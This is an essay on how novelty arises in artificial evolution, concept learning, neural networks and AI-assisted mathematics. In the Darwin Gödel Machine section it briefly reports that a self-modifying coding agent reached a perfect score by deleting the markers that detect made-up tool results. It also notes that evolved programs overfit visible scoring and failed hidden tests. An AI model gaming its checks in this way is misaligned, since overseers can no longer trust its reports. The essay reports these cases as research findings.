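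Banzhaf and colleagues remain doubtful because the few models that had passed the test were still far less diverse and complex than nature. Channon's own later work supports this. *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) counts Geb as the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the revised test, but the complexity of Geb's agents grew only with the logarithm of the limits on population and network size. Channon estimates that a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce at most about 53 active genes per agent, whereas a nematode worm has about 20,000. Novelty kept appearing in Geb, but it slowed so much that more computing power would hardly help.

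Subtracting the shadow's activity changed the result of a recent study. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran 20 simulations, each two million steps long, of agents that eat one another. Agents inherit traits such as speed and lifespan, and each value of a trait counted as one "gene". Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs and levelled off in four, and the trend was unclear in the other eight. After they subtracted the shadow's activity, the totals were bounded in all 20 runs and even declined, and new activity was mostly zero. They judged the curves by eye, and they suggest that counting individuals or species instead of genes might give a different answer.

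Bedau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that this choice of components is a weakness. Someone has to decide what to count before the test begins, so the test cannot directly detect a new kind of component. They expected major novelties to show up indirectly, as the origin of multicellular life would in a count of cell types.

Other researchers have instead used checklists of requirements for open-ended evolution. In 2019 Arend Hintze described a simple program said to satisfy every proposed requirement, and concluded that people should study complexity and diversity instead of open-endedness. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, rejected that conclusion. A simple program that meets every requirement could equally show that the list is incomplete. As of December 2025, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability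 Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), researchers still did not fully agree on a definition of open-ended evolution.

### Rewarding the steps on the way

In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami asked the narrower question of how a single complex ability evolves. They used Avida, a descendant of Tierra in which self-copying programs earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on numbers. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, and EQU takes at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement.

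EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when Lenski and colleagues also rewarded the eight simpler functions, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. No particular simpler function was essential. The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they depended on many earlier ones, a few of which had been harmful when they appeared. This dependence on earlier mutations is potentiation, as in Lenski's bacteria, but here the researchers could inspect every ancestor.

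The experiment shows that mutation and selection can build a function with many interdependent parts. It doesn't show that the intermediate steps are rewarded in nature, because Lenski and colleagues supplied those rewards themselves. They also rewarded only nine functions, ending with EQU, so a population that could perform all nine would gain no reward for evolving another.

### Searching for difference

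Often nobody knows which steps to reward. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which drops the goal and rewards whatever differs from what came before. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a way to describe behaviour, such as where a robot ends up in a maze.
2. Measure how far each new behaviour is from its nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours.
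3. Let the individuals with the largest distances reproduce.
4. Add sufficiently unusual behaviours to the archive, so that repeating them no longer pays.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze where the direct line to the exit led into dead ends. Selecting the robots that finished closest to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search solved it in 39, although it never used the robots' distance from the exit.

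Direct selection failed because the route to the exit first leads away from it, so robots that started along it scored worse than those stuck in a dead end. Novelty search does not keep rewarding robots for ending up in the same dead end, because that is no longer new. It also tends to move from simple behaviours to complicated ones, since the simple ones run out.

But novelty search works only if the space of behaviours is small enough or well enough organised. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could keep doing something new simply by wandering further away, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for direct selection. In the closed maze, robots eventually run out of new places to end up. The designer still decides what counts as different, and a poor choice can reward endless differences that nobody cares about.

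### New and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to exclude such pointless differences. They imagine an observer who sees a system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: however much the observer has seen, if they stop learning at that point, there will always be later products that they predict even less well.
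- Learnability: the more of the earlier products the observer has seen, the better they predict any given later one.

A television showing random dots fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns that every picture is equally likely, and after that nothing becomes harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, each switch may be novel, but what the observer learned from earlier channels does not help with the next one.

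By this definition, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended. The program improved at the board game Go by playing against itself. People can learn from its strategies, and as training continued it found new ones that beat the earlier ones, but it produces only Go strategies. Another system, AdA, trained an agent on 25 billion variants of simulated tasks. The agent kept gaining abilities, but novelty began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. They therefore call a system open-ended over a stated period, such as a month for AdA.

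Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Aircraft designs that teach an engineering student something new may be incomprehensible to a mouse and obvious to a superintelligent alien. So no closed deterministic system is open-ended for every observer, because Broad's archangel could predict everything it produces.

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), including Stanley, used a trained network as the observer. The network, trained on captioned pictures, turns each image into a list of numbers, and images that people would describe similarly get similar lists. A simulation scored highly if it kept producing images whose lists were far from those of all its earlier images. The team scored all 262,144 automata in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and its number of live neighbours, and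 Conway's Game of Life ranked in the top 5%.

That is a reasonable check on the method, since enthusiasts have long found Life unusually rich. But the score covers only part of each run, so it cannot show that novelty continues. Random starts in Life on a finite board usually settle down, as the R pentomino does. Kumar and colleagues supplied the families of simulations to search, and the network's measure of difference came from pictures that people had taken and described.

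### Language models that write the variants

Random changes to a program usually break it. Since 2023, several systems have replaced random mutation with a language model that rewrites programs. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. The language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the result, and good programs go into a database that the system draws on for its next request to the model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the database can preserve variety by keeping separate populations, or by keeping the best program of each type, with types defined by features such as length. Preserving variety in this way is a compromise between novelty search and selection for a goal.

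AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the programs it evolved were usually search methods rather than answers. Each program had a fixed time to search and was scored on the best answer it found. One request to the language model could therefore lead to many search steps that each took little computation.

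AlphaEvolve depends a good deal on people. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user writes a description of the problem, a starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot alter. Experts spent many months adjusting these to steer it towards valid solutions. The method also works only in fields where a computer can score the results (*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). The 48-multiplication method was new to everyone, but the goal of using fewer multiplications was decades old. With a fixed score, the search also cannot improve further once it finds the best possible answer.

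*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps each, by four systems related to AlphaEvolve on 16 tasks. The runs typically followed a "jackpot-then-flat" pattern, with one lucky improvement and then little progress. The best program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most steps went into variants that led nowhere.

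Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine types and checked a sample by hand. The most common type adjusted numbers in the program, while edits that changed its structure were among the most likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On programming-contest problems, some gains disappeared on hidden tests, which suggests that the programs had adapted to the visible scoring.

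These runs were too short to show what a longer search would find. But the recycled lines show that counting new programs is a poor way to measure how much is new in them. Bedau and colleagues' counters would have the same problem if someone treated every distinct program as a component and left out the shadow.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues described in 2025, applies the same approach to the system doing the rewriting. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets the model read and edit files. Each round has three steps:

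1. Pick an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Have it rewrite its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks and, if it still works, add it to the archive.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine for generating several solutions and choosing among them. Some low-scoring agents in the archive had high-scoring descendants, much as some harmful mutations in Avida led to EQU. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, the agents improved much less.

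The language model, the tasks and the rule for choosing agents never changed, so the improvements came from using a fixed model better. Scoring also remained a weak point. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for not making up the results of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up results.

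## How a learner can acquire a concept it could not express

In one of Plato's dialogues, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is. They wouldn't recognise it if they found it, and if they already knew what it was, they would have no reason to search.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty a modern form in 1975, as an argument about how minds learn concepts:

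1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what the concept covers and test it against examples.
2. A learner has to state the hypothesis in concepts that it already has.
3. If those concepts are enough to state the hypothesis, the learner could already express the new concept.
4. If they are not enough, the learner cannot form the hypothesis, let alone test it.
5. So no learning can make a mind able to express more than it could before.

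Psychologists' experiments on concept learning fit this description well. An experimenter invents a word, "dax", for objects that are small or red, and people work out the rule from examples. If the objects come in two sizes, two colours and two shapes, there are eight kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 ways of dividing them into daxes and the rest. Each example makes some of the 256 more believable and others less, but no example adds a 257th. Fodor said that people in such experiments only settle on a belief about concepts they already have. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare the situation to a programming language, since no program written in Python makes Python able to express anything it could not express before.

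Fodor later drew stronger conclusions. In 1981 he allowed that people might learn concepts that combine simpler ones, but argued that hardly any everyday concept does, because attempts to define ordinary words had failed outside technical cases such as "prime number". He concluded that nearly all concepts, including "carburettor", were innate. In 2008 he decided that people cannot learn even compound concepts. To test whether the daxes are the green or triangular things, a learner has to think of things as green or triangular, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. He still thought experience might help people acquire concepts, because they could learn a stereotype and their brains might then settle on a concept without any reasoning.

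Some philosophers reject step 1 because people learn to shoot a free throw without testing hypotheses. According to Rule and Piantadosi, these philosophers offered no concrete account of how concept learning would work instead. The more productive replies accept step 1 and look closely at how people acquire a particular concept.

### How children learn to count

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children's counting refutes step 5. In her *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she describes three systems that deal with quantity before a child understands counting:

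- One keeps track of individual objects, up to three or four, but has no symbols for numbers.
- One represents approximate amounts and cannot tell ten from eleven.
- One supports grammar and separates one thing from several, as "a dog" and "dogs" do.

None of these can represent exactly ten. Middle-class American children can recite number words and go through the motions of counting shortly after their second birthday, but at that age the words are mostly a memorized list without meanings. A child who understands only "one" and "two" will hand over a random handful when asked for three.

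Psychologists measure this understanding by asking a child to give a certain number of objects. In the version that *Early number word learning* describes, the child gives toy cars to a puppet. The experimenter first asks for one car, then raises the number by one after each success and lowers it by one after each failure. A "two-knower" gives the correct number at least two times out of three when asked for two cars, but not when asked for three. A child who passes with five is considered to understand how counting works.

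Children learn "one" first, "two" about seven to nine months later, and then "three" and sometimes "four". At about three and a half they seem to grasp all the remaining number words together. Carey calls the process bootstrapping. Children memorise the list, match its first few words to small sets, and notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object. Then they conclude that this holds for every word on the list, including those that meant nothing to them before.

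Carey argues that the change is real because a child's results agree across very different tasks. Children who have not made the leap also cannot say what number results when someone adds one object to a set whose number word they don't understand, and children who pass one such test pass the others. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* reviews more recent studies in which children show partial knowledge of the number just above their level. These studies weaken the case for sudden leaps, but Carey's main claim is about what children can express before and after the change, however long it takes.

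### What the last step assumes

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and understand the first three. Both conclude that the next word on the list always means one more object. Fran then learns that "ten" follows "nine". Jan instead learns that "none" follows "nine" and "one" follows "none", so she says "one" for a plate of eleven cookies, and also for twenty-one.

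Jan follows the twins' rule as faithfully as Fran does, so the rule alone does not give a child the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues list what Jan would also need to know:

- The list has a first word that never comes after another.
- Two different words never have the same next word.
- The list contains nothing that one cannot reach by starting at the first word and moving along.

But mathematicians use these axioms to define the natural numbers, so a child who knew them would already have the concept and would not need bootstrapping.

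The philosopher Georges Rey raises a more general objection in *Innate and Learned* (2014). He argues that a child must already be able to represent both the order of the words and the sizes of sets to notice an analogy between them, so bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power that Carey wants it to explain. Rey accepts that children become able to use more of that power. Carey replies in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) that people can learn new basic concepts, which no combination of their old ones expresses.

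### A program that passes through the stages

One way to find out what bootstrapping presupposes is to write a program that does it and look at what the programmer had to put in. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, gave their program these operations:

- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
- ways to combine sets, find their overlap, remove members, and pick out a single member
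- "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- ways to move forwards and backwards along a memorised list of number words, and to check whether two words are the same
- recursion, which lets a rule apply itself to another set

They left out any operation that turns one number into the next, and any that counts in cycles. A hypothesis was any combination of the operations that assigns number words to sets. Two of the possible rules, put into English, are:

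```
Three-knower    "one" if the set has one member
                "two" if it has two
                "three" if it has three
                otherwise no answer

Counter         "one" if the set has one member
                otherwise remove a member, find the word for
                what is left, and answer with the next word
```

Given three ducks, the second rule removes two, one at a time, and matches the remaining duck to the word "one". It then moves two steps along the list, to "two" and then "three". The same rule works for any set, as long as the list is long enough.

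The program received simulated pairs of words and sets, some with the wrong word for the set. The words occurred as often as they do in recorded speech to children between 20 and 40 months old. The program scored each rule by Bayes' theorem, multiplying how plausible the rule was at the start by how well it predicted the words. Short rules started out more plausible than long ones, and recursive rules started out less plausible than they would have without recursion.

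A calculation using the settings that Piantadosi and colleagues chose for their main result shows why the leap comes late and then happens quickly. The penalty made recursive rules about 72 billion times less plausible at the start. With a list of ten words, a rule that gives the correct word for a set assigns it a probability of 0.775, and a rule that gives no answer assigns it 0.1. Each correct use of a word above "three" therefore improves the counter's odds against the three-knower by a factor of 7.75. If the two rules were otherwise equally plausible, thirteen such uses would outweigh the penalty. Large number words are rare in speech to children, so the evidence builds up slowly, but once there is enough, the program replaces the entire rule.

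The program passed through the stages of knowing "one", "two" and "three" and then switched to the counter. When the data paired one word with a single object and another with any larger number, it instead learned the difference between singular and plural. When the words started again at "one" after "five", it learned the cycle, although Piantadosi and colleagues had to steer its search towards certain kinds of recursive rule.

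The match with children depends partly on the program's settings. Without the penalty on recursion, the program makes the leap soon after learning "one". With a very large penalty, it stays at "four" for a long time. A wide range of penalties in between gives the familiar stages, but the model cannot be used to predict the age at which children make the leap. Riley, Savelson and Singh (2023), in *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, tried other combinations of basic operations and word frequencies and found that the program reached the natural numbers through the observed stages only under very restricted conditions. The model therefore proves that composition can produce the leap, but it is much weaker evidence that children make it this way.

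It also answers only part of the objection from Rips and colleagues. The program could form cyclic rules, and it rejected them on ordinary data because they were longer and fitted worse. But Jan's problem is that her list of words loops, whereas the program is given its list from the start. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how children learn that the next word is always new. They suggest that a learner who has met a new word fifty times in a row should not expect an old one on the fifty-first. This is plausible, though children sometimes conclude the opposite. Piantadosi and colleagues quote an interview with a child who believed that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero.

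### What the learner could have expressed all along

The counter consists entirely of operations that the program had from the beginning. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, offers a way to decide whether this amounts to building in the answer. A learner's latent hypothesis space contains every hypothesis it could form, while its explicit hypothesis space contains only those it has formed and can now compare, test and use. Perfors compares the latent space to everything that someone could type on an English typewriter with unlimited paper, which includes *The Tempest* but no poem in Russian. The explicit space corresponds to the pages that someone has actually typed, which are the only ones people can read, edit or burn.

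The program's latent space is infinite. After runs of a million steps, Piantadosi and colleagues kept about 11,000 of the best rules. The counter was in the latent space from the start, much as the genome of the citrate-using bacteria was in the space of possible genomes before any cell had it.

Perfors argues that no learner can add to its latent space in a way that anyone could explain. An explanation would have to describe a process that adds hypotheses, and all the hypotheses that process could add would already belong to a larger latent space. Perfors therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". It does seem true, but "trivial" seems too strong, because the limit can matter in particular cases. If Piantadosi and colleagues had left out the operation for moving forwards along the list, their program could not have learned to count from any data. Crutchfield's jump to a new model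 class has the same limit, since an agent can invent a counter only if its language can describe one.

The distinction also answers much of Fodor's 2008 argument, which assumes that a learner must have a concept before testing a hypothesis that uses it. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, objects that doing something once does not require the ability to do it, since a beginner can hit a bullseye by luck. Many cognitive scientists think that minds generate hypotheses partly at random, as Piantadosi's program does. If so, a learner can stumble on a combination it could not have produced at will, test it, and keep it if it works. The learner then has a new ability, gained by weighing evidence, as Fodor required of learning.

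Perfors points out that a concept can have parts that are not themselves concepts, so people's failure to define "carburettor" in words does not show that it has no parts. Piantadosi and colleagues add that if thinking is computation, a sufficiently powerful language of basic operations can express any concept, given the right operations. They claim only that this is possible, and nobody has written the program for "bureaucrat". Having the right operations also matters, because logic and recursion alone would not let a learner without colour vision pick out red things by sight.

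The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to Fodor that evolution could not have foreseen every future culture and so could not have equipped people with concepts for all of them. This objection works against a stock of ready-made concepts, but not against a latent space of possible ones. Evolution could have given people the means to form concepts without foreseeing each concept, just as the builder of a typewriter does not need to foresee what people will write with it.

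So Fodor's 1975 conclusion holds as a limit on what a learner can ever express, but his 2008 conclusion that nobody learns concepts does not hold. The limit may be very distant for people. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds probably have no expressive power left to gain in theory, because they can already carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. But people have little time and memory, so replacing a long rule with a short one can let them think things that were previously out of reach in practice. Rule and Piantadosi count this as a meaningful gain in expressive power.

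Acquiring a concept can take a lot of work even for a learner who can already express it, as fractions show. Carey regards fractions as another case in which children outgrow their old concepts, because children who know only whole numbers, with addition, subtraction and multiplication, cannot represent one-half as a number. But mathematicians define fractions as pairs of whole numbers. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) stand for the same fraction because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2, which takes only multiplication to check. A child who can multiply and think about pairs therefore has everything the definition requires. Even so, Carey reports that half of the college-bound American students who take the SAT, a university admissions test, do not understand fractions and decimals.

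## Novelty in trained neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the calculation does well on a large set of examples, and after that they usually stay fixed. A network that generates pictures or text is then a fixed rule applied to a starting input, often with some random numbers added. Unlike the rule of the Game of Life, this rule is learned from examples that people made, so one can ask how much of the network's output was already in those examples.

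The philosopher Margaret Boden drew two distinctions in *The Creative Mind* (1990) that help with this question. An idea can be new only to the mind that has it, or new in human history. The schoolchild who rediscovers the glider is creative in the first way and Conway's group was creative in both. Boden also distinguished three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a collage does.
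- Exploring works within the rules of an existing style, as when a composer writes another fugue.
- Transforming changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that the old style excluded. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he gave up the home key in music.

The classification depends on how someone states the rules, as it does with Taylor's kinds of novelty in computer evolution. For example, if someone defines the style as any sequence of notes, Schoenberg's work counts only as exploration within it.

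### Why a perfect learner could only copy

Image generators give the clearest evidence on combining, because a theory predicts their individual outputs. Many are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to each training image in small stages until only noise remains. The network learns to reverse the stages by estimating how to change each pixel so that the noisy image becomes more probable. To make a new image, engineers start from pure noise and apply the changes the network estimates.

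Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. For any finite set of training images, a formula gives the ideal change exactly:

```
pull on a pixel  =  (1 / amount of noise) × the sum, over all training images, of
                       (probability that this noisy image began as that one)
                     × (the shrunken value of that image's pixel − the current value)
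```

Each step moves the noisy image towards an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to be the original. Suppose the images have a single pixel and the training set contains one black image (−1) and one white image (1). If the noisy pixel is at 0.2 when noise makes up half the variance, the probability that it began as white is 64%. If it is still at 0.2 when noise makes up only a tenth, the probability is 98%. The pixel also moves towards white, which raises the probability further. The process therefore ends exactly on one of the training images.

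A diffusion model that learned its objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real models sometimes do this, but they also make pictures unlike any in the training set. Their originality must come from learning the objective imperfectly, in a way that still produces sensible pictures.

### New images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two limits on convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. Such a network changes each pixel by looking only at a window around it, and it treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output. They worked out the best approximation to the ideal formula that a network with these limits could reach:

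| Limits on the network | What the best possible network produces |
|---|---|
| None | Exact training images |
| Treats all positions alike | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Sees only a small window | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

In a finished mosaic, each pixel has the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this rule with two training images, one all black and one all white, and a window of three by three pixels. Every pixel must then have the majority colour of its window. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy the rule, because at least six of the nine pixels in any window match the centre. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels whose edges wrap around, horizontal stripes alone give about 4.9 million allowed pictures from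 the two training images.

To test the theory, they gave the formula and some trained networks the same starting noise and compared the results image by image. The formula needs no training, but they did have to measure one thing in the trained networks, the size of the window at each stage. It starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels. The table gives the median r², the share of the variation in a network's output that the formula accounts for, for two convolutional designs:

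| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The abstract gives 0.95 for the best match on the photographs, so the second decimal place shouldn't carry much weight. The version in which patches keep their original positions fits the UNet's faces best. Eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every portrait, and the UNet's window can grow large enough to include the picture's edges, which lets the network locate each pixel.

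The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes generate trousers with three legs, and the formula produces three legs from the same noise. By the time fine detail forms, each part of the image depends only on what is within a few pixels of it, so whether it becomes a leg doesn't depend on how many legs the trousers have.

The theory is less accurate for networks with self-attention, a mechanism that lets every part of an image influence every other. For a publicly available network of this kind, the median r² on 100 images was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for simply copying training images. Some of the network's pictures were incoherent and closely matched the predicted mosaic, while others were coherent and hardly resembled it. In the largest group, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli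 do not fully explain how attention does this. The most capable image generators rely on attention and also follow written descriptions, so the theory covers only simpler networks.

For those relatives, it answers the question fairly completely. The images are historically new, since no training set contained them, and they are made by combining pieces of the training images. Anyone with the training images, the window sizes and the starting noise can calculate nearly the whole picture without running the network. The images and window sizes also determine the set of possible mosaics. As Wolpert warned about search algorithms, the limits help only if they suit the material. Nearby pixels in a photograph usually belong together, and moving a shirt to the left doesn't change what it is. In the face experiment, where position matters, the UNet that used position drew more structured faces.

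### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In research on language models, which are networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, "emergence" acquired its own meaning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Leonardo Berti and colleagues, covers about a hundred papers on the subject, most of which equate emergence with such jumps.

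In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring can create the jump. Many tests count an answer only if every token is right. If an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, the chance of a perfect answer is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy on each token | Perfect ten-token answers |
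|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When a score gives no partial credit, a model whose accuracy on each part of an answer rises from 0.50 to 0.80 seems to have learned almost nothing, while a further rise to 0.95 seems to bring a new ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, some of the abilities on Wei's list improved smoothly with model size.

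The addition results fit this explanation. If the answers have four digits and the model gets each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies per digit of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. Model size doubled about once between the first two scores and nearly four times between the last two, so accuracy per digit rose no faster per doubling in the second step. This check is rough because carrying makes the digits depend on one another.

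But the jump remains for someone who needs the whole sum to be right. The reply shows that the jump was predictable from another measurement, which undermines the part of Wei's definition about prediction. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that other studies have questioned how many abilities the smooth account covers. In 2024 Sheng Lu and colleagues offered a further explanation, that larger models are better at using examples in a prompt and benefit more from training in following instructions.

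### Whether this is emergence at all

Complexity researchers David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell and neuroscientist John Krakauer argue that neither suddenness nor surprise has much to do with emergence in the scientific sense. McKenzie likewise finds that nobody has shown discontinuity to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. Krakauer and colleagues give a reason why discontinuity isn't sufficient. If a program inside a network works only once its last piece is in place, performance will jump when training supplies that piece, but the jump is not evidence of how the program is organised.

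They require a coarse-grained description inside the network that explains its behaviour without reference to individual weights, as fluid dynamics explains a flow without following each molecule. They look for it in a new internal organisation, compressed representations that the network uses, or a small set of basic components from which it builds the rest.

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts produce structure that nobody put in, as in a gas or a crystal. Any emergence in a language model would be "knowledge-in", because the model takes in a vast amount of structured text and training adjusts every weight individually. Knowledge-in emergence is possible, since brains and ant colonies also acquired their organisation from complex environments. But good test results can't establish it, because training may simply have programmed the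 behaviour into the weights.

Their verdict on language models in 2025 was that the evidence was provocative but incomplete. The findings they weigh include these:

- As some networks grow, their error falls, rises and falls again. Ordinary curve fitting can do the same, so Krakauer and colleagues don't count this as emergence.
- In a network that classifies images, Guth and Ménard found that the peak of this error curve coincides with a change in how the weights are organised. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability.
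- A language model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. A later study described what it had learned as a large bag of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the representation produced the model's moves.

The requirement is reasonable for anyone who wants "emergence" to mean the same in computing as in physics. It is stricter than McKenzie's definition, under which a network that can add has an emergent property simply because no single weight can add. The ability is not historically new under either definition, because addition was in the training text and the network's design already allowed weights that add, as one would expect from Fodor's argument.

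Krakauer and colleagues distinguish capability from intelligence, by which they mean solving many problems with a few compact ideas. They compare language models with calculators, which surpass people at arithmetic without being intelligent in this sense. The comparison is much weaker now, because in 2026 models began to settle questions that had stumped mathematicians for decades, sometimes in a few pages. A short proof is a compact idea, but it doesn't show whether the network's internal organisation is also compact, so that part of their question is still open.

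### A counterexample to an old question

In mathematics, an operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. When a globe rotates, the line through its poles is invariant. In any finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers with at least two dimensions, every operator has an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space and larger than a single point. The invariant subspace problem is whether the same holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, for operators that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor.

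Experts disagreed about whether every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without one on more general spaces, which need not have angles. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that no such operator exists on Hilbert space, but withdrew it within days because of a gap. Enflo argued for the same conclusion in 2023.

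On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator on Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The paper came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the proof through three separate checkers and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space, not a more general space.

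*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes where the ideas came from. The operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones that act on larger and larger finite blocks. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had obtained in October. OpenAI's result solved an easier problem, about subspaces that stay invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) Claude had its proof nine days after reading the construction.

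OpenAI's construction uses projections that commute with the operator to keep the blocks apart. A projection maps the space onto a subspace, and if it commutes with the operator, that subspace is invariant. The method that solved the easier problem therefore produces invariant subspaces, which a counterexample to the harder problem must not have. Claude's construction instead links copies of the same block through small perturbations. This coupling seems to be the main new idea, since earlier work had already used blocks, and Enflo and Read had already shown that operators without invariant subspaces exist on other spaces.

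People supplied the question, decades of partial results and the training text. An internal research model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and worked with Claude to improve the writing. In Boden's terms, the result is new in history, and the method mostly explores an existing style of construction while changing one of its rules. Whether that change counts as transformation depends partly on how broadly one describes the style.

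### A by-product of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). The model found a new lower bound concerning the zeros but did not prove the hypothesis. The work took two sessions and 31 million tokens of output, roughly the length of two hundred novels.

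Anthropic identifies one step of the proof as new. The proof estimates the rank of a quadratic form, meaning the number of independent directions in which a certain expression is not zero, from its first and second moments. By a familiar inequality, the rank is at least the square of the sum of the eigenvalues (the form's strengths in its main directions) divided by the sum of their squares. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1, 0 and 0, this gives 16/10, so the rank is at least 2. The moment calculation did not surprise specialists. The decisive step, in Anthropic's account, was the "courage" to treat the whole space at once, including the directions where the form is negative. The rest relied on important earlier work.

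So the new part was a choice about how to apply known tools. Many human proofs are new in the same way, and it is hard to say why this should count for less when a model does it. Channel Insider's report also describes the human contribution, which was a short and very ambitious request. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude's help.

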